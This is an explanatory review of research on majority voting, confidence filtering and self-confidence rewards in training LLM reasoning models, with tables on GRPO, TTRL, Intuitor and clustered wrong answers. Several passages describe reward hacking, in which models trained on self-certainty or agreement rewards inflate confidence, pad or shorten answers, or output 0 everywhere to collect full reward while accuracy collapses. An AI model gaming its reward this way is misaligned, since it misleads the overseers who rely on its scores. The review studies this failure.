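Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) tested filtering directly in *Adapter Thickets*. They used GRPO to train each of four instruction-tuned models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama, on 2,000 problems from MATH. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. They then sampled 160 responses per problem from each model, both with and without the adapter.

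The filter ranks responses by average log-probability. It divides the 160 responses into two, four, eight or 16 groups and, in each group, keeps everything, the top half, the top quarter or only the most probable response. Cross-validation on other problems from the same benchmark determines the share to keep. Each remaining response gets one vote.

Filtering raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by an average of 0.51 percentage points before GRPO and 0.01 points after it. The table, calculated from their results, gives this change for each benchmark. Countdown consists of arithmetic puzzles, and Knights & Knaves consists of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

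| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Countdown | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Knights & Knaves | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Before training, nearly all of the filter's benefit came from two of the five benchmarks, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Most of that benefit disappeared with training.

The filter helped in all 16 of Williams and colleagues' settings before training but in only six afterwards. Those settings are four groupings of the same responses for each of four models, so they are closer to four independent results than to 16. In all four models, the filter's average gain fell from between 0.4 and 0.6 points before training to between −0.1 and +0.1 afterwards.

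With two groups, the filter lost most of its benefit in the second half of training. It added an average of 0.5 points before training, 0.4 about halfway through and nothing at the end. Differences this small are uncertain, but they suggest that a moderate amount of RLVR doesn't necessarily make confidence useless.

After training, correct responses still had a higher median log-probability than incorrect ones in all four models. That comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so log-probability may have become worse at separating correct from incorrect responses to the same problem without changing the overall result. Williams and colleagues offer another explanation, that a trained model leaves "little dissent to filter".

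Better selection among the responses could still, in principle, have raised accuracy considerably. Oracle accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if any of its 160 responses is correct, exceeded majority voting by an average of about 30 points before training and 31 points after. But that gap includes problems on which only one or two responses were correct, some of them by luck. On Knights & Knaves, at least one response was correct for almost every problem.

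A better sign of lost dissent is the correlation between errors, which rose from 0.28 to 0.46 for Llama during training. Errors in independent samples from one model become more correlated as problems separate into ones it nearly always solves and ones it nearly always gets wrong. A filter can help little with either kind. Under the earlier assumptions, the 10% filter that turned a 40% minority into a majority would raise a 5% minority only to about 10%.

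GRPO also lowered the accuracy of plain majority voting in three of the four models, by 1.7 to 4.8 points, and raised it by 0.3 in the other. Single-response accuracy rose in all four, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. Llama's majority-vote accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 58.5% a quarter of the way through, then fell to 51.5% by the end. Measuring within-question AUROC at the same checkpoints would show whether the filter failed because the ranking got worse or because too few correct responses remained.

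### Where the signal survives

Low entropy doesn't by itself mean confidence has become uninformative. A model's entropy can fall because it has stopped making mistakes, because it now writes the same solution in more uniform wording, or because it has abandoned valid alternative methods. Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR methods and found that entropy did not predict which models would be most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems.

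More importantly for voting, wrong traces had higher average entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. Yu and colleagues checked this on problems with at least eight right and eight wrong traces, so that problem difficulty could not explain the difference. In ten of the 12 models, the confidence interval excluded equal entropy. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and chose this comparison after the fact. Still, the result suggests that models usually remain less certain in their wrong traces after RLVR, even if the difference is too small to change many votes.

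Filtering still helps some reasoning models. The clearest case is DeepSeek-8B, which gained an average of 5.5 points from DeepConf's 10% filter. But DeepSeek-8B learned from another model's output, and imitation can preserve justified doubt in a way that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't. This might help explain why its confidence was unusually informative. No one has tested that explanation by training copies of the same base model each way and comparing how much filtering helps.

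## What happens when confidence itself is the reward?

Some training methods reward a model's confidence directly, without checking whether its answers are correct. Accuracy often rises at first, but with longer training it usually falls, in some runs to zero, while confidence keeps rising.

### Certainty rewards and agreement rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides these self-confidence rewards into certainty rewards, which depend on the token probabilities within one trace, and agreement rewards, which depend on how many traces for the same problem end in the same answer.

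*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which keeps the GRPO algorithm but replaces the check on the final answer with self-certainty as the reward. Kang and colleagues had previously used this score to choose among finished responses. A trace gets a positive advantage if its self-certainty is above the average for traces on the same problem. Two entropy-minimisation methods, RENT and EM-RL, instead reward low average entropy in the next-token distributions.

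Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards agreement among traces. It samples a group of traces, treats their most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every trace that matches it and 0 to the rest. If five of eight traces end in 18 and three end in 20, the five get 1 and the three get 0, even if the right answer is 20.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Intuitor raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO reached 63.6% whether the labels were correct answers or majority answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while both versions of GRPO left it at about 8.5%.

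Not all such gains reflect better reasoning. Training with Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. The untrained model often wrote repetitive text in the chat format, so much of this gain probably came from learning to write a coherent answer.

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared three self-confidence rewards with training on correct answers. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

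| Model | Before training | Majority answer (TTRL) | Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Low entropy (RENT) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | +5.2 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | +4.5 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | +4.4 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | +1.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +2.4 |

Majority answers helped all four models, but the certainty rewards did almost nothing for the two Llama models.

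### Why accuracy rises at first

He et al. argue that all these methods sharpen the model, making its most likely answers even more likely. This helps on problems where the most likely answer is right and hurts on the others.

Suppose that 70% of the problems in a set are easier, and 70% of a model's traces are correct on them. On the harder problems, only 30% of traces are correct, and most traces agree on one wrong answer. A single trace is then right 58% of the time. Complete sharpening would leave only the most common answer to each problem, raising single-trace accuracy to 70%.

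But a majority vote over many traces would already have scored about 70% before training. Sharpening gives a single trace the benefit of voting without making the vote more accurate. On harder problems, it also removes the correct traces that a weighted vote would have needed.

### The self-confirming dynamic

Yang and colleagues work out how majority-vote training changes a model's answers to one problem over time. They group all wrong answers together and write p for the probability that a trace is correct. The model samples an odd number K of traces, of which C are correct.

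Suppose the correct traces are in the majority. They each get a reward of 1, so the group's mean reward is C/K and its standard deviation is √(C(K − C))/K. After GRPO's usual normalisation, the average effect is to raise the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by the learning rate η times

√(C(K − C)) / K

If the wrong traces are in the majority, the log-odds fall by the same formula. If all the traces agree, nothing changes.

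With three traces, the formula gives 0.471 whether one or two are correct. The expected change in the log-odds is therefore

η × 0.471 × [P(two correct) − P(one correct)] = η × √2 × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The average change in the log-odds is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. If p is 0.6, two traces are correct 43.2% of the time and one is correct 28.8% of the time, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.068η. If p is 0.4, the two percentages swap and the log-odds fall by the same amount on average. The table shows both cases with a learning rate of 0.1.

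| Training steps | p, starting at 0.6 | p, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 88 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 155 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 865 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Progress slows towards the end because most groups are unanimous by then and provide no training signal. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any odd K of three or more, p moves towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below.

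Majority-vote training can lower average accuracy even in a model that is right more often than not. In one example, a model is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 20% of the time on the other half, an average of 55%. Training raises accuracy to 100% on the first half but lowers it to 0% on the second, so the average falls to 50%.

The threshold of one half comes from grouping the wrong answers together. If they are scattered, a correct answer reached by 30% of the traces can still be the most common, and training will reinforce it. The analysis also leaves out clipping and any penalty for drifting from the starting model. More importantly, it treats each problem as if it were the only one in training.

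### How certainty training can help and then hurt

The two-answer dynamic moves in one direction on each problem, so it can't explain why accuracy on the same problem would rise and then fall. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) construct a small example in which self-certainty training produces this rise and fall.

In their example, a response has two tokens. The first selects one of three branches, only one of which is correct. The second token's uncertainty depends only on the branch. One wrong branch is uncertain, adds 0 to the response's self-certainty, and has an initial probability of 0.80. The correct branch adds 1 and has an initial probability of 0.19. The other wrong branch is very certain, adds 2, and has an initial probability of 0.01.

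Training multiplies these probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), then rescales them to sum to one. The parameter θ starts at zero and keeps rising. The table, calculated from their formulas, also gives the AUROC of self-certainty, which would be 0.5 at chance.

| θ | Hesitant and wrong | Correct | Certain and wrong | Average self-certainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
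| 1 | 57.5% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 2.19 | 24.2% | 51.5% | 24.2% | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 1.48 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 25.3% | 72.7% | 2.10 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 3.21 | 0.00 |

At first, nearly all wrong responses are hesitant, so rewarding self-certainty mostly replaces them with correct ones. Once hesitant responses are rare, the same reward mostly replaces correct responses with certain, wrong ones. Throughout training, self-certainty is lowest for hesitant wrong responses, higher for correct ones, and highest for certain wrong ones. Self-certainty stops predicting correctness because training changes which wrong responses the model writes.

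Lu and colleagues chose the starting probabilities to produce this reversal, so the example shows only that it can happen. The reversal requires a wrong path that is more certain than the correct one, but that path can be very rare at the start.

### Collapse in experiments

Real models show the same rise and fall. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero.

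In one example about the divisors of 284, the overtrained model computed 284/2 = 142, then listed and checked the divisors repeatedly but left out 142. Its response had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the response from the best checkpoint. The repeated checking made the text more predictable without correcting the mistake.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-certainty training collapsed in every setting they tried. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the collapse came after about 200 steps, while majority-vote training of the same model stayed stable.

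Majority-vote training failed in most of the other models. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer to unrelated questions was 0. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. All its traces for that question answered 0, so it received the full reward. A vote over those traces would have chosen 0 too, even though their reasoning contained the right answer.

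Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained Qwen2.5 models for up to 340 steps. Rewarding self-certainty alone led to stock responses of about 100 tokens with almost no entropy, between 0.03 and 0.17. Rewarding agreement alone made responses longer and raised their entropy. Each reward eventually reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K to 0.0%.

Using the two rewards together delayed the collapse to about step 240. When Joarder and colleagues also restrained the updates that reduced entropy most, the model's accuracy at step 340 was still about 89% of its best.

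### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when training is stopped. The same paper that reports a fall to zero also reports that Intuitor raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 39.2% to 43.5%. That figure comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Choosing it required problems with known answers, which these methods are supposed to work without.

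The results from Yang and colleagues probably have a similar explanation. In their main comparison, TTRL trailed their method by two points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by the end of training it trailed by about 22. The gains in the first table above therefore seem to come from before the collapse.

He and colleagues found that every self-confidence reward they tested eventually led to a fall, and that the timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model directly with Llama-3.2-3B. Majority-vote training did not improve the standard instruction-tuned version, but it substantially improved a version that they had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning traces.

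Certainty training can also fail in opposite ways. Joarder and colleagues saw very short responses, while Yang and colleagues found that Intuitor and RENT produced excessively long ones. Both can raise a response's average confidence per token. Suppose 80 of a response's 100 tokens have a confidence of 16 and the other 20, where the model is uncertain, have a confidence of 4. The average is 13.6. Leaving out the uncertain tokens raises it to 16. Keeping them and adding 900 predictable tokens, each with a confidence of 16, raises it to 15.8. Either way, the model gets a higher reward without resolving what it was uncertain about.

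Lu and colleagues found further evidence that the average is part of the problem. When they rewarded certainty only on the most certain tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. When they rewarded it only on the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early gain and finished at about 60% accuracy.

### Wrong votes can still give useful updates

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, dispute the self-confirming dynamic's implication that majority-vote training should make a model worse on every problem where most of its traces are wrong. All problems share the same model parameters, so an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. They estimate that in a batch of 64 or more problems, a problem's own traces account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

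Errors from many wrong votes do the most damage when they point in the same direction, because they add up. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the batch size. Updates based on correct answers share a direction, so in large batches their total grows almost in proportion to the batch size. With unrelated errors, going from 64 problems to 256 would therefore roughly quadruple the useful part of the update but only double the error.

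Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same traces to compute the update each model would get from majority answers and from correct answers. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction in every model, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error.

The clearest test uses 76 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base's majority vote got wrong, all from one training batch. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label. TTRL's original results also fit this account. TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, which would be impossible if training only sharpened each problem's existing majority.

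This defence does not extend to certainty rewards, which favour the same kind of response on every problem, so their errors share a direction and don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues found that the update from Intuitor, a certainty reward, was measurably further from the correct-answer update than the majority-vote update was. They also found that reversing up to 30% of the correct-answer rewards at random did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share according to response length ruined it.

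In the main batch, the comparison covers only the 164 of 256 problems with both right and wrong traces, so it leaves out the error that arises when every trace is wrong. On those problems, training on correct answers produces no update, but majority-vote training can still reward the most common wrong answer.

The result is also about single updates, and small differences can accumulate over a long run. Training on correct answers still ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems, while majority-vote training mainly improved single traces. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or when a model sees the same problems repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues' model made this kind of shared error when it answered 0 to everything.

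### What is left for a weighted vote

Once a model has been trained to increase a confidence score, a high score is weaker evidence that a trace is correct. Intuitor compares the self-certainty of traces for the same problem and reinforces those that score highest, whether or not they are correct. A confidence-weighted vote uses the same comparison at test time, so it gives extra weight to the errors that training has favoured.

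In the three-branch example, training makes confidence filtering worse than a plain vote. Suppose each branch leads to a different answer. Before training, a plain vote returns the hesitant wrong answer, but keeping the 10% most confident traces recovers the correct one, because only 1% of traces are certain and wrong. At the peak of training, the correct answer has 51.5% of the traces and wins the plain vote, but the same filter returns a wrong answer because certain, wrong traces fill the top 10%.

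The weights may also become too similar to change the vote. Intuitor uses the self-certainty score as its reward, and Yang and colleagues found that the variance of the rewards shrank as they trained Qwen2.5-7B with Intuitor and RENT. If the scores also converged among traces for the same problem, weighting by them would give nearly the same result as a plain vote.

Agreement similarly becomes less informative after majority-vote training, because a large majority may reflect either the evidence in a problem or the reward for agreeing. Token confidence could remain more informative because this training doesn't target it directly, but sharpening leaves fewer minority answers for it to support.

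These experiments measured the accuracy of single responses and plain majority votes, so they don't directly show how a confidence-weighted vote would perform after such training. The closest evidence comes from a method that Lu and colleagues designed to prevent collapse. It rewards a response only if its self-certainty exceeds that of most other responses across most parts of the certainty range, and it excludes some responses from the updates. The responses it kept were 4.7 points more accurate than the full batch early in training and 2.2 points more accurate by the end.

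We would expect that decline if self-certainty became less informative, but it is weak evidence of this. The method also drops responses shorter than 550 tokens and whole groups with identical rewards, so the advantage may come partly from length or from keeping easier problems.

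## What happens when the wrong answers agree?

Models often repeat the same wrong answer even without training that rewards agreement. A vote then returns that answer, and confidence weights rarely correct it, because the wrong answer already has more votes and its traces are often as confident as the right ones. Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more often, but it also makes them rarer.

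### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They start with the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. If that answer is wrong, they sample 15 more at random. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

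In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on factual questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but sampling could expose a smaller share of them.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate errors from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

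| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its AUROC falls to 0.46 on self-consistent errors, which follows almost directly from how those errors are defined. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with the error. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it would be 0.46 if 92% of the correct answers were also unanimous.

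The drop for token probability is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors, which means those errors had a higher probability than correct answers slightly more than half the time.

A probe is a small network trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activations. For the last row, Qwen2.5-14B read the question and Llama's answer, and a second probe used Qwen's activations. Combining the two probes recovered a little over half of the loss.

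Tan and colleagues expected a second model to help because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But some of the benefit may come from the second model's greater knowledge. In a test on self-consistent errors from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879.

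These were ordinary instruction-tuned models giving short factual answers, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning traces. The results also concern detecting errors across questions, not correcting them. Voting cannot correct a self-consistent error because none of the samples is right.

### Measuring partial agreement

Wrong answers can also agree only in part. Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give wrong answer a, then

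collision index = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose three of eight samples are correct and five are wrong. If four of the wrong ones agree, the index is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. The table shows how the result of the vote changes as more of the five wrong samples agree. The correct answer wins a weighted vote if the mean confidence of its samples, divided by that of the samples for the leading wrong answer, exceeds the ratio in the last column.

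| Split of the five wrong samples | Collision index | Plain vote | Confidence ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0 | Correct, 3 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.2 | Correct, 3 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.3 | Tied, 3 to 3 | 1.00 |
| 4, 1 | 0.6 | Wrong, 4 to 3 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Wrong, 5 to 3 | 1.67 |

In Qwen3, Althoubi found a higher index with thinking on than with it off in all ten comparisons.

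| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

A sign test on the ten comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.001, but the comparisons are not independent, because they involve only two sets of weights and both model sizes answered the same problems. Six of the ten differences have individual confidence intervals that exclude zero.

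The index can also be computed only for problems with at least two wrong samples, so the averages for the two modes cover different problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had 25 such problems with thinking on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems with at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before matching. The tenth comparison, AMC with the 32B model, had shown the largest rise before matching but had only seven matched problems.

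Qwen3-8B also gave fewer distinct answers on MATH-500 with thinking on, 339 instead of 522. This is weaker evidence of clustering, since a model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives fewer distinct answers anyway.

### More agreement, but fewer errors

The collision index can rise without any wrong answer gaining votes. Suppose that with thinking off, 50 of 100 samples are correct, 20 misread the problem in the same way, and 30 contain slips that all lead to different answers. The index is 0.16. If thinking corrects 25 of the slips, the index rises to 0.63, although the misreading is no more common. The correct answer's lead over the misreading grows from 30 votes to 55.

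Althoubi found a large offsetting effect in the real data. Problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct were 2.7 times rarer on average with thinking on. They were rarer in all ten comparisons, by a factor of 1.4 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond and 6.5 for Qwen3-32B on AMC. Agreement among wrong answers matters mainly on these problems, because a correct majority wins the vote however the errors are distributed.

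The two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both groups, so the smaller gain need not reflect clustering. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

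If clustered wrong answers hurt voting, the effect should appear on problems where at least one sample is correct but fewer than half are. Majority voting solved 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. For Qwen3 8B, the figure was 6.7% with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3 32B, it was 14.9% with thinking on and 20.1% with it off. These differences are in the predicted direction, but Althoubi could not confirm the loss statistically (p = 0.10 across pairs of models). The reasoning models were so accurate that they left few problems of this kind.

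### Why clustering defeats confidence weights twice

When wrong samples agree on an answer, their votes add up, so the confidence weights must overcome a larger total. In the eight-sample example, the confidence ratio that the correct samples needed rose from 0.33 to 1.67 as the five wrong samples converged on one answer.

Wrong answers that cluster also tend to come with high confidence. If nearly every trace ends in the same wrong answer, few of the model's choices along the way can have had much chance of changing the answer. Uncertainty about how to word a step can still lower token confidence, but it has little to do with the answer.

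On less one-sided problems, some traces reach other answers, and the model may be just as confident in those answers. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this by drawing 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and measuring each sample's answer margin. This margin is the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote minus that of the next most probable letter.

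Samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10, which is odds of about 22,000 to one. These figures come from 69 questions that Bahuguna kept out of the earlier analysis, and both passed thresholds set in advance.

Bahuguna concludes that dissenting samples are as committed to their answers as agreeing ones. The advance test doesn't quite establish this, because it required only that dissenting samples have high margins, without comparing them with the others. A comparison of correct and incorrect samples comes closer to what a vote needs:

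- **Across all questions:** 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10. The difference is 5.9 percentage points, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.9.
- **Within the same question:** the difference averaged −1.4 points, with an interval of −5.0 to +2.2.

The margin therefore helped somewhat in predicting which questions the model gets right, but did not detectably help in picking out the right answer from its answers to a given question. This result comes from one small model without reasoning training, and it uses the margin at the answer rather than average confidence over a trace.

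Althoubi's released records could help show whether the confidence gap narrows as wrong answers cluster, because they contain the answer and all twelve confidence signals for every response.

### Agreement as evidence of correctness

Bahuguna's main finding is that a majority vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single random sample on most GPQA-Diamond questions, 56.6% of them for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

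Voting can lower accuracy on most of the questions in a set without changing the average. Suppose a model answers three questions. On each of the first two, 20% of its samples are right and 60% agree on one wrong answer. On the third, 60% are right. A single sample is right 33.3% of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets the first two questions wrong and the third right, so its accuracy is also 33.3%.

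So "voting hurts most questions" largely means that the model's most frequent answer is wrong on most of them, and that voting discards the occasional lucky correct answer. This is hardly surprising for Llama, since guessing among four options would score 25%.

Agreement among samples was a poor way to identify these questions in advance. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen but only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, on questions where fewer than half of its samples agreed.

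Bahuguna also tried accepting an answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. For Qwen, this used 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64, with almost the same accuracy. Using the known answers to pick the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6%. That upper bound is somewhat too high, because it uses the same samples to pick the number and to measure accuracy.

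In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model. Each run consisted of 50 samples for one question. In 77% of GPT-4.1's runs on GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The most common answer was wrong in 52% of all its runs, so errors were only slightly less likely when the samples strongly agreed.

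Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often, but their agreement was a better sign that the answer was correct. In 62% of runs, at least 80% of the samples agreed. The answer was wrong in 36% of those runs, compared with 48% of all runs on the same questions.

Some of this agreement may come from an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions into two new random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time.

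Shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%. A bias against D can't explain that drop, since the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may account for part of it.

The data have other weaknesses. The main runs came from 53 students on a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, at the same accuracy, but the test was too small to confirm that this agreement was less informative.

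GPT-4.1 was also not asked to reason step by step. When GPT-4.1-mini was asked to, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%, so the 48% figure may not apply to reasoning models.

In Althoubi's comparison, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with thinking on, but it remained a useful signal. Turning thinking on lowered agreement's AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks combined. These figures compare answers to different questions.

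More recent commercial models also make consistent errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each of 800 financial questions, for example with reworded text or reordered options. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of all errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

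Cases this consistent produced 60% of the errors, but they also made up nearly 90% of all cases. Their error rate was 5.8%, compared with 33.7% for the rest, so consistency was good evidence of correctness here. The test also varied the question, whereas a vote draws repeated samples for one fixed prompt.

### How much of the agreement exceeds chance

Wrong samples could agree simply because the model favours one wrong answer, so independent samples often give it. Or the samples could depend on one another in some further way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026).

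The researchers looked at runs in which the most common answer was wrong. For each run, they used other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated votes by drawing independent samples with those probabilities, and compared the level of agreement in the simulated votes that also produced a wrong answer with the level in the real vote.

For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. A simpler simulation that spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55%. The researchers also used one fixed procedure to sample five open-weight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. For these models, the first simulation reproduced 100% to 106% of the agreement on both benchmarks. The researchers attribute the small excess over 100% to estimating the preferences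 from only a few runs.

We would expect the open-weight result, since samples for one question are independent when the prompt and settings stay fixed. Their agreement can be explained by the model being more likely to produce one wrong answer than any other.

The shortfall for GPT-4.1 probably comes from the students' different prompts. Suppose one prompt leads 90% of samples to answer 12, and another leads 90% to answer 15. Pooling the two runs gives each answer a probability of 45%, so simulated votes agree only about half the time, although 90% of the votes in each real run agree.

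The run counts fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini without step-by-step prompting has the lowest figure on each benchmark. It had nearly seven runs per question, while the other combinations of model and prompt had about 2.5, so its estimates pooled more prompts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that allowing preferences to vary between runs more than accounts for the shortfall on AIME. They caution that they can't separate the effects of the models from those of the sampling procedures, because the two changed together.

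Wrong samples can therefore agree strongly without influencing one another. The decomposition leaves open why the model prefers a particular wrong answer.

### Where the shared wrong answers come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may agree because models learn common mistakes from their training data or pick up biases during fine-tuning, but they did not test either idea. If the mistakes come from misconceptions in widely used text, different models should often make the same ones.

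There is some evidence that different models' wrong answers agree. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions, about twice the rate expected from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 shared a wrong answer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and with Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance.

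Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 cases in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, 3.5 times as many as expected if the models' errors were independent. But hard questions alone would produce some excess, because all models are more likely to get them wrong.

The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues report seems to conflict with Ding's result. However, their figure includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. A question with four options also allows far fewer different wrong answers than a free-form question does.

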